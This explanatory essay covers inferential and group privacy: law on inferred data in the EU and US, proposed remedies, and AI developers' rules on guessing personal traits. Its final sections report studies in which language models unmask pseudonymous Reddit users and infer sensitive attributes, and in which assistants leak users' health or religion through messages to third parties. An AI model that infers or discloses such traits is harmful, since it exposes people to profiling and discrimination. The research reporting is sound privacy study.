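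Loi and Christen argue that the group can't have a right because its members are scattered and unaware of each other. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, concludes from the same fact that the members need collective representation, which data protection authorities could provide. Loi and Christen accept that third parties may act for the people affected, but object to calling this collective because, they say, the third parties would be defending many individual rights and not one right of the group.

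In practice this may matter little, since an authority could sue the same company for the same conduct under either description. It matters more when the group's members want different things. Of the 200 buyers in the health study, 60 have the condition and 140 don't. If an insurer charges all of them more, a more accurate test that told them apart would help the 140 and hurt the 60. Anyone representing the buyers as a group would have to choose between them. This is a good reason to doubt that such a group has a single interest for a right to protect, though all 200 could still agree to oppose the higher charge altogether.

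Mühlhoff avoids the problem by treating predictive privacy as a common good that belongs to the whole community. He points out that a prediction often does each person too little demonstrable harm to justify going to court, even when the total harm to society is large. But someone still has to decide which predictions are acceptable, and people who gain from a prediction will disagree with those who lose.

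### Collective control in practice

Privacy law mostly deals with the relationship between a person and the company that collects their data, which the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen calls vertical. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that the economic value of data comes largely from horizontal relationships, meaning what one person's data reveal about similar people. In one of her examples, someone shares pictures of his tattoos, and the authorities use such data to detain another person as a suspected gang member. Even if the man who shared the pictures consented to every use of them, he couldn't consent on behalf of the person detained.

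Paying people for their data or giving them more control over it wouldn't solve this, because both leave the decision to the person who shares. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to make such decisions, taking into account everyone whom the data affect. This could mean forbidding some data collection that individuals have agreed to, or requiring some that they would refuse, as governments already do with the census. Her proposal doesn't depend on whether a group can hold a right, but it requires institutions that people have reason to trust, and a government that wants to find gang members may be a poor judge of whether to use the tattoo pictures.

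Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in putting collective control into practice. In 1998 First Nations in Canada set out the principles of ownership, control, access and possession, under which a community, and not only its individual members, controls information about itself. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, published in 2019, apply similar ideas worldwide. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

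The dispute between the Havasupai and Arizona State University shows why individual consent can seem inadequate. The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, university researchers took blood from members of the tribe, who understood it was for diabetes research. The consent form was much broader and mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders". The researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. One paper suggested that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, whereas the Havasupai traditionally believe they originated in the canyon.

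Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these uses in 2003 at a student's presentation of his doctoral research at the university. The tribe banned the university's staff from its land and later sued. As Amy Harmon reported in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* (2010), the university's governing board agreed to return the tribe's blood and pay $700,000 to 41 of its members. The geneticist who had led the research maintained that she had acted ethically. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the tribe as a whole had a right against the research.

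Part of the complaint was about ordinary consent, since the donors said they had never agreed to these studies. But a finding about inbreeding also concerns members who gave no blood, and better consent forms would have protected the donors' right to choose without giving those other members a say. A tribe can give them a say through its council, which can negotiate with researchers, set conditions and refuse. Its members clearly know that they form a group, and Loi and Christen explicitly leave open whether such groups can have a right to inferential privacy. The buyers in the health study have no council, so a legislature or regulator would have to set the conditions for them.

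Collective control has its own drawbacks. A council can overrule members who want to take part in research, and it may not speak for people who have left the community. Nor can a council stop researchers from learning much the same things from closely related peoples who agree to take part. In 2002, the Navajo Nation declared a moratorium on genetic research. The moratorium kept outsiders from drawing new conclusions from samples taken on Navajo land, but it made it harder for doctors to learn which genetic findings from other populations apply to Navajo patients.

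## How does the law treat inferred data?

The buyers in the health study have no council to negotiate for them, so their protection depends on legislation. European law protects the people whose data went into a model and, separately, the people it is applied to. Data protection law often doesn't cover the model itself. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but statutes in California and Washington mention inferences more explicitly than EU law does.

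### One inference in three stages

Suppose the researchers turn their results into a simple model and sell it to an insurer in the EU. A woman applies for a policy and lets the insurer see her shopping receipts. She has bought the product, so the model estimates a 30% chance that she has the condition.

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. During training, this is the volunteers' records. These include health information, so the researchers need a special justification such as explicit consent, and each volunteer can ask to see her record or withdraw. The woman has no such rights, because none of the data is about her. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent must weigh them against the interests of the people in the data, but not those of the woman or anyone else on whom it may later use the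 model. The GDPR also requires an organisation to assess high-risk processing in advance. That duty covers risks to "natural persons" in general, which could include her, but it gives her no enforceable right.

Once the researchers have a finished model, they need to know whether it still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this at Ireland's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that trained models are not always anonymous, since some can reproduce parts of their training data. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, either directly or by asking the model questions. The assessment must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

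This test protects the volunteers. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw inferences about people who were not in the training data, but it does not count that ability against a model's anonymity. The insurer's model consists of two percentages, 30% for buyers and 5% for everyone else, from which nobody could recover a volunteer's record. It is almost certainly anonymous, so the researchers can sell it without asking the volunteers or anyone else. The board also lists differential privacy among the measures that can help a developer show that a model is anonymous. So the better the researchers protect the volunteers, the more easily the model falls outside the GDPR, and the more freely they can pass on a tool for making judgments about people who never volunteered.

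If the researchers trained the model without valid consent but then made it anonymous, the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not make the insurer's use of the model unlawful. The authorities could still act against the researchers, for example by fining them or, if proportionate, ordering the deletion of the data set or the model. Deleting the model would remove the owner's copy of the pattern, which deleting one volunteer's record can't do.

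The GDPR applies again when the insurer enters the woman's purchase into the model. Its definition of profiling includes using personal data to "analyse or predict" someone's health, finances or behaviour. The insurer therefore needs a legal ground, must tell her what it is doing and must give her access to her data. The estimate is probably personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. But she would struggle to use her right to have inaccurate data corrected. If she is healthy, the insurer can reply that it claimed only that 30% of buyers are ill.

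| Stage | Does the GDPR apply? | Who has rights under it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the volunteers' records | Yes, unless the records are anonymous | The volunteers |
| Keeping or selling the model | Not if the model is anonymous | Nobody |
| Using the model on the woman | Yes | The woman |

### When does a guess count as sensitive data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An organisation may use them only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Two rulings extend this protection to ordinary facts from which someone could infer one of these traits.

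In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, the CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner online counts as processing special categories of data because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the ruling, this is "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person". The case began when the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money refused to file a declaration of private interests, which Lithuania required from the heads of such organisations. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published them online. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the court rejected a narrower reading of the GDPR because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others, which did not fit the rest of the regulation. That reading was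 possible because the GDPR refers to data "revealing" someone's religion but to data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation.

The inference in the Lithuanian case was almost certain, since a man who declares a husband is very unlikely to be straight. The CJEU went further in October 2024 in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' data without proper consent. The court held that the GDPR doesn't prevent national law from letting competitors sue over such breaches, and that the customers' orders, with their names, delivery addresses and choice of medicines, were health data.

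People often buy such medicines for a relative or to keep at home. For this reason, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had recommended that the court not treat the order data as health data, as Fratini (2024) explains. The court replied that it is enough if the customer is likely to be the user. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch also reports the point that an order reveals somebody's health whether the medicine is for the customer or for another person. It calls the court's main argument, that the GDPR aims at a high level of protection, an all-purpose weapon.

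Wrong guesses about a person can also fall under the European ban on using sensitive data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU said that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief about someone can violate her privacy, but this ruling answers the question for European law. In the same judgment, which the EDPB quotes, the court held that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item makes the whole set subject to the ban.

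In none of these rulings did the court say how strong an inference has to be. If the rise from 10% to 30% in the health study were enough, the purchase itself would be health data, and a shop might need explicit consent to keep the receipt. A shop that sells unscented lotion might need it too. A court could avoid this by distinguishing medicines, which are meant to treat illness, from lotion, or by considering what the shop does with the record. The insurer's estimate is easier to classify. The insurer is deliberately trying to find out about the woman's health, so a court would probably treat the estimate as health data even though it is only 30%.

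### Scores and the right to an explanation

The GDPR also limits what an organisation may do with an inference. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. For years credit agencies could argue that Article 22 did not apply to them, because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions.

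SCHUFA, a German agency, scores people by grouping them with similar borrowers. After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would owe one but not know how the score worked.

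Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. This prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

German law also bars lenders from relying on a score calculated exclusively from address data, and it requires the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. A lender therefore can't refuse a careful borrower only because her neighbours don't pay, though it can still use her address as one factor among several. The referring court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

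Article 22 doesn't cover most lookalike audiences, because an ad rarely has a serious enough effect on anyone. A company can try to avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision. After *SCHUFA* this should no longer work if the employee simply follows the score, but an outsider will often find it hard to prove how much the employee relied on the score.

OQ had also wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated her score. The CJEU ruled on a similar request in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula isn't enough. It may be enough to tell her how far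 different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

Under this ruling, the insurer might tell the woman that the model would have given her 5% instead of 30% if she hadn't bought the product. She would then know that the purchase had counted against her, and could explain that she had bought the product for her mother. The ruling does not clearly entitle her to the statistics behind the pattern, so she might not find out that 70% of buyers are healthy or that the volunteers came from a clinic's waiting room. Without these facts, she could hardly judge whether the pattern is good evidence about her.

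### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans some inferences. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply to AI systems rather than personal data, so a company can't avoid them by making its model anonymous. The person's consent doesn't exempt the company either.

| The AI Act bans | Exception |
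| --- | --- |
| Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if it already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering biometric data sets that the user obtained lawfully, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement |

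The ban on biometric sorting would prevent a company from offering Wang and Kosinski's face model as a way to find out who is gay. It would not cover the earlier model that estimated sexual orientation from Facebook likes, because likes are not biometric data. The European Commission interprets the emotion ban similarly in its February 2025 guidelines. It says that an employer may not infer a worker's mood from her face or voice, but that the ban does not cover software that analyzes the tone of her emails.

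The word "solely" also narrows the ban on crime prediction. A court in the EU could probably still consult a program like COMPAS, which rated Eric Loomis's risk of reoffending in Wisconsin, as long as the judge also considered the facts of the case. The ban is aimed at predictions about people whom there is no factual reason to suspect. The act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't be the only basis for a prediction.

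The ban on biometric sorting also omits health from its list of traits, so it may not cover Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff's example of a model that detects depression from a job applicant's voice. Whether the emotion ban covers the model depends on whether depression counts as an emotion or a medical condition. An employer who used it would still face the act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software, but the EU has postponed those rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved changes to the act and that its main provisions would stay in place.

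### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A draft leaked shortly beforehand would have undone much of the case law on inferred data by limiting special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. An order for painkillers would then probably have counted as ordinary data. The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, was "quite relieved", as Newman reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025).

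The final proposal would still have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information about an identifiable person would not necessarily count as personal data for everyone who holds it. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed this in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also rejected the change. The Commission had also wanted to rewrite Article 22, on which the *SCHUFA* ruling rests. An early draft by the member states dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

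The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two of the provisions described in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, would make it easier to learn patterns from other people's data.

The new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names. Suppose the researchers in the health study replaced the volunteers' names with codes and gave the file to a software company that couldn't look up the codes. The file would not be personal data for that company, so the GDPR would not apply when the company used it to learn the link between the product and the condition. The data would become personal again if the company passed them to someone who could identify the volunteers.

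The other provision, Article 88bis, would confirm that a company may use personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of its legitimate interests, without asking for consent. People could object, but a single objection would barely change the pattern a model learns. A narrower exception covers health data and other special categories. KIberblick explains that such data may be in a training set only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would not cover a retailer that deliberately trained a model on customers' due dates, as Target did. But a language model could learn from millions of ordinary posts how people with a certain illness tend to write. After training, deleting the posts that mention the illness would not remove that knowledge from the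 model.

Commentators disagree partly about whether Article 88bis changes anything. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for a new rule, according to a summary in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. KIberblick writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The Austrian privacy group noyb disagrees. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text assumes the company's interests prevail, even over those of people who have never been its customers, and its founder Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". By contrast, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had recommended that the EU adopt the Commission's original versions of both AI provisions, and complains that the authorities resist any meaningful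 limit on what counts as personal data.

If noyb is right, the target person has more to lose than the volunteers. The article covers operating an AI system as well as training it, and her interests count in the balancing test only when a model is used. A rule that decided the test in advance would remove much of its value to her.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), although Germany mainly objected that it protects trade secrets too weakly. None of this is law yet, and the two sides can negotiate only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, so the text could change considerably.

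### Inferences in American law

Discrimination cases such as the one over Meta's housing ads concern how a company uses an inference. The California Consumer Privacy Act also covers the inference itself, which counts as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, intelligence and so on.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, explained in March 2022 that state law requires a business to tell a Californian what it has inferred about her if she asks what it knows. This applies even if the business made the inference itself and used only public records. For example, a shop that has labelled a customer as pregnant must tell her so, but only if she asks. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm.

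Her other rights are weaker. She can tell a business to delete personal information it collected from her, but that arguably excludes anything it inferred. A separate law, the Delete Act, fills part of this gap for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. It lets a Californian send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. They must delete inferences too, because inferences are personal information. Deletion doesn't remove the pattern behind an inference, so a broker that later buys new data about someone can draw the same conclusion again unless the law stops it from using that data.

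Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers inferences almost exactly like the one in the Target case. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for example by machine learning, and uses to link a person to a health condition. The attorney general's guidance gives a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as an example. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for something the customer has asked for, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

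Washington's approach avoids the problem that *Lindenapotheke* creates for receipts. A purchase of lotion is not health data there until the shop uses it to estimate whether the customer is pregnant. The shop can therefore keep the receipt for refunds but needs her consent to make that estimate. However, outsiders can't easily see what a company does with a receipt. It is also unclear how the law applies to a system that never labels anyone as pregnant. A lookalike model, for example, may only rank a woman by how closely she resembles a seed audience of expectant mothers.

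The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it accused the data broker InMarket of sorting people into audiences such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy", partly based on where their phones had been. InMarket agreed to stop selling precise location data. The FTC went further in December 2024, alleging that another broker, Gravy Analytics, sold inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, and that selling them was itself an unfair practice. The resulting order bans the company from selling or using sensitive location data, with limited exceptions, and requires it to delete products developed from its historical data.

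FTC orders can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum, which the agency accused of misleading users about facial recognition, had to delete the algorithms it had developed with their photos. But these orders are settlements that bind only the company involved. They show what the FTC considered unfair at the time, and a later commission may disagree.

The First Amendment limits how far US legislators can restrict the use of data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing, and said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. A law that banned a company from drawing an inference would probably be challenged on these grounds. A law against refusing someone a job because of an inference would be safer, because it regulates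 conduct rather than speech.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, and Brent Mittelstadt propose a remedy that applies when someone draws an inference. They argue that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, giving people weaker rights over them than over the facts they supply themselves. One of their examples is *YS and others* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant for a residence permit were personal data but an official's legal analysis of them was not. The applicant therefore had no right under data protection law to see or correct the reasoning behind the decision.

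"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes an extra duty for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she considers unreasonable.

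Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the insurer in the example would have to justify using shopping receipts to judge someone's health and show that a study of 1,000 volunteers applies to its customers. It couldn't show this if the volunteers came from a clinic's waiting room. The woman could therefore challenge the inference without proving that 30% is the wrong number, as she would have to do under the right to correct her data. The rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet have since given people part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, but they mainly help a person understand a decision and do not require the company to justify its inference in advance.

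The main objection is that "reasonable" doesn't settle the hardest question. Statisticians can test whether an inference is reliable, but not whether it is acceptable for an insurer to act on it. People who agree that smoking causes cancer still disagree about whether smokers should pay more for insurance. Regulators and judges would have to decide such questions case by case, and companies wouldn't know the answers in advance. Legislators could settle some of them beforehand, as Germany did by banning credit scores based only on an address. People also can't use a right to challenge an inference unless they find out about it, which they seldom do.

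### Purpose limitation for models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier start from the middle row of the table, where nobody has any rights. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one for which it collected them. The rule stops applying once the data or the model is anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that a model trained for medical research could therefore be used to assess insurance customers or job applicants without breaking the rule.

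They would therefore attach the purpose to the model. Whoever trains a model would have to define what it is for, and nobody could use it for anything else, even if it contained no personal data. The insurer could not buy the researchers' model if the declared purpose was medical research. The rule would apply even if the woman didn't know about the model or couldn't prove that it harmed her. This is the only one of the three remedies that directly controls who may have and use a pattern. It would also give the volunteers' consent more meaning, since they could help medicine without helping insurers.

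General-purpose models are the biggest problem for this proposal. Nobody trained GPT-4 to infer where Reddit users live, yet it could infer that one of them lived in Melbourne. If a language model's declared purpose can be to help with whatever users ask, the limit excludes almost nothing, but if the purpose has to be narrow, most of today's language models would be illegal. A regulator could instead require every company that uses such a model to declare its own purpose, but that would regulate particular uses and no longer tie the model to the purpose it was trained for.

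The rule would also block useful second uses of a model. A model that predicts heart disease for one hospital might help another plan its staffing, and lawmakers would need a way to allow this. Nor can the rule stop others from using a pattern that the researchers publish. If their article reports that 30% of buyers have the condition, the insurer can apply that percentage without the model.

### Regulating use and harm

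Solove would largely give up on classifying data. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. Consent becomes "a complete farce" when a company can infer things that its privacy notice never mentioned, and extra protection for sensitive data fails when a company can infer the same facts from ordinary data. He thinks privacy laws face serious difficulties whether or not they recognise inferences.

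The first half of this argument overstates the role of consent in Europe. Solove writes that the GDPR requires people to opt in, but a company can often rely on its legitimate interests instead, and its other duties still apply without consent. The second half is stronger, and recent European law illustrates it. If probable inferences count, as they did in *Lindenapotheke*, it is hard to explain why a receipt for lotion is not health data. But if the rules cover only direct statements, as in the leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, companies can avoid them by inferring what they are not allowed to ask.

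Solove's alternative, in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), is for the law to regulate data by how an organisation uses them and the harm or risk this creates, rather than by category. A shop could then keep its receipts without special permission, while an insurer that used them to estimate people's health would face strict rules. This has an advantage over the other two remedies when the pattern is public or comes from a general-purpose model, because the rules would apply wherever the insurer got the 30% figure.

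Harm is a difficult basis for a law, however, because the people affected often don't know about it or can't prove it. Exposure can also harm people before regulators notice the risk, as may have happened to the psychiatrist's patients whom Facebook suggested to each other. Categories of data are a cruder basis, but a company can check in advance whether it holds medical records. Under a law based on harm, it has to predict whether a use will hurt someone, and it has an interest in concluding that it won't.

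Legislators can reduce this problem by banning specific harmful uses in advance. Under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, nobody has to prove that a particular worker was harmed because her employer's software inferred anger from her face. But such bans cover only the uses that legislators have thought of. The act's ban on using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race or religion, for example, does not cover health.

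## What do AI developers tell their models not to infer, and does it work?

The AI Act bans only the uses that legislators thought of, but a language model will attempt almost any guess someone asks for. Its developer can train it to give an inference refusal, which means declining to state or act on a guess about a person's attribute. Developers also set rules for their customers, which are easier to compare because the companies publish them.

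### Rules for customers

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It also covers Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* and Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, the open models it released in 2025.

| | Guessing sensitive attributes | Identifying people | Locating or tracking people |
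| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bans classifying people by their behaviour, traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes" | Bans face recognition databases without consent and real-time biometric identification in public | Bans attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private information without authorisation |
| Anthropic | Bans sorting people "based on their biometric data" to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Bans unmasking anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm" | Bans tracking someone's "physical location" without consent |
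| Google | Bans using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent" | Same rule | Bans tracking or monitoring people "without their consent" |
| Meta | Bans attempts to "infer private or sensitive information about individuals" without a legal right | Same rule | Same rule, if the location is private |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest. It isn't limited to faces and voices, so it would cover a tool that guesses sexual orientation from Facebook likes, which the AI Act's ban on biometric sorting doesn't cover. Other bans in the policy, such as those on inferring emotions at work and on predicting crime solely from profiling, closely follow the act. OpenAI lists the act's banned practices on a separate help page, but its usage policy has no geographical limit.

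Anthropic's policy has no clause specifically about guessing people's traits from their writing. A customer who did this could still break its rules against violating privacy laws or monitoring a person's online activities without consent. The policy allows companies to use Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess applicants for loans or jobs, as long as a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the applicant knows that AI was involved. This partly addresses Mühlhoff's worry about predictions made without a person's knowledge, but the company doesn't have to tell applicants what the model guessed about them.

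The Google and Meta rules in the first column depend on local law. If a country lets a company infer a customer's religion without asking her, neither rule adds much protection.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention working out where a photograph was taken. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude receives no metadata with an image, so it can't read any coordinates a phone stored in the file. Claude can still recognise a street sign or a skyline.

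### Rules for the models

A usage policy binds the customer, and the company enforces it mainly by watching for violations and closing accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models should behave. In its October 2025 version, a model must turn down requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is on the public web. The examples under this rule concern phone numbers, home addresses, social security numbers and credit cards. These are all records that somebody could leak, so they give a model little guidance about a guess, which may not exist anywhere until the model makes it.

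Another rule in the document allows models to "transform or analyze" text that the user supplies, which includes classifying it, even if the result would otherwise be prohibited. OpenAI's reason is that a user who already has the content gains little from a transformed version. This reason applies better to a translation than to a case where a user pastes in a stranger's posts and asks for her religion, which he doesn't already know. The rule also forbids adding new disallowed content, and a strict reader would take that to exclude guessing her religion.

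Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution it published in January 2026, lists privacy among the values that Claude should weigh against others, such as access to information. The company is stricter about faces. Its developer guide states that Claude can't be used to name people in images and "refuses to do so". In 2024 Anthropic published the standing instructions for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to respond as if it were "completely face blind". If a user said who was in the picture, the model could discuss that person but not confirm that the face matched.

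### Ungrounded inference and sensitive traits

Much of the vocabulary for these refusals comes from two of OpenAI's system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The first, from 2023, covered GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The card used the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that the image and the user's text don't justify. OpenAI measured how accurately the model attributed sensitive traits such as race, then trained it to refuse most such requests. OpenAI thought equal accuracy for every group wasn't enough, because the harm could still differ depending on how people used the tool. The model also learned to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos. The test included celebrities, members of Congress, and OpenAI employees, who stood in for private individuals.

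The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applied the idea to voices. It defined an ungrounded inference as one that nobody could make from the audio alone, such as a guess about a speaker's intelligence or religion. It defined "sensitive trait attribution" as inferring something that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for the first kind of inference and to answer requests for the second cautiously, for example by saying that someone sounds British. The final model responded correctly in 84% of the tests, up from 60% for an early version.

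The distinction works well for a question about intelligence, where refusing keeps the model from presenting a prejudice as an observation. It fits group inference less well, because a cue can support a conclusion weakly or strongly. Wang and Kosinski's model correctly picked out the gay man in 81% of pairs, even though a man's face can't establish his sexual orientation. An inference that seems ungrounded today can also become partly reliable once somebody collects enough examples from other people. A person may also have more reason to fear an inference when it is well grounded.

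What models can infer about a photo's location can change quickly. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI found it somewhat reassuring that the model could seldom narrow a location down further than a city. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that people were using a newer OpenAI model, o3, to identify individual restaurants and bars from photos.

### How often do models refuse?

Models mostly comply when asked to estimate a writer's age, because the request looks like a reading comprehension exercise and is harder to recognise than a request to name a face. When Staab and colleagues asked nine models about Reddit users in 2023, Google's PaLM 2 refused about 11% of the requests and the other companies' models refused far fewer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still describes such requests as harmless-looking prompts that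 don't trigger refusals.

Refusal rates for the newest models are hard to find, but accuracy tests set an upper limit on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly inferred 65% of the attributes in one set of Reddit-style texts, so it can't have refused more than 35% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 named 26% of 860 pseudonymous Reddit users at least once. Anthropic's rule against unmasking people applies to someone who intends harm, and the researchers who ran the test did not. But a model usually receives only the text and the question, so it usually can't tell a researcher from a stalker.

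### Inferences that developers make themselves

Developers also draw inferences about their own users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for how ChatGPT should treat people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI can apply these only if it knows which users are in that age group, and GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* reports that they came with an age-prediction classifier for ChatGPT's consumer plans. In January 2026, OpenAI said the system's cues included the account's age, the hours when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. Google and Meta estimate their users' ages in a similar way.

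Estimating a user's age from their active hours is group inference, because the link between the two must come from other people's accounts. If only a small share of users are under 18, many of the people flagged may be adults, a problem that arises with any uncommon trait. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a teenager can correct the mistake by sending a selfie to a verification company, which means disclosing more personal data.

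ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new sentence in OpenAI's privacy policy in May, stating that the company doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics. The wording resembles a clause in California's privacy law, which lets people limit some uses of their sensitive data but exempts companies that don't use it to infer characteristics. OpenAI's sentence doesn't cover sensitive characteristics inferred from other data. The time of a message isn't sensitive data, for example, so a company could keep such a promise and still infer that someone is an observant Jew because she never writes on Saturdays.

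Personalisation is a less visible source of inferences. Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and connected apps in a memory, which they use to tailor their answers. If a user has bought glucose monitors, her assistant may look for a low-sugar breakfast without anyone mentioning diabetes. She may well appreciate this, but such inferences become a problem when the assistant writes to somebody else.

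### What an assistant's messages give away

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipient of an assistant's message can guess a private fact about the user. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether an assistant states a secret outright. In an example from the paper, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes. It never names the illness, but it asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and the travel coordinator infers that the user has diabetes.

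The researchers invented ten people and gave each a memory of 27 harmless statements about topics such as work, hobbies and shopping. They then added three records to the memory that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as pregnancy, gout, Muslim faith or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine request, such as one about a flight or a company dinner. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records.

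Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the outgoing message and guessed the sender's private attributes. It might guess correctly by luck or from the harmless statements, so the researchers repeated everything without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

leakage = average of (L with the records − L without them)

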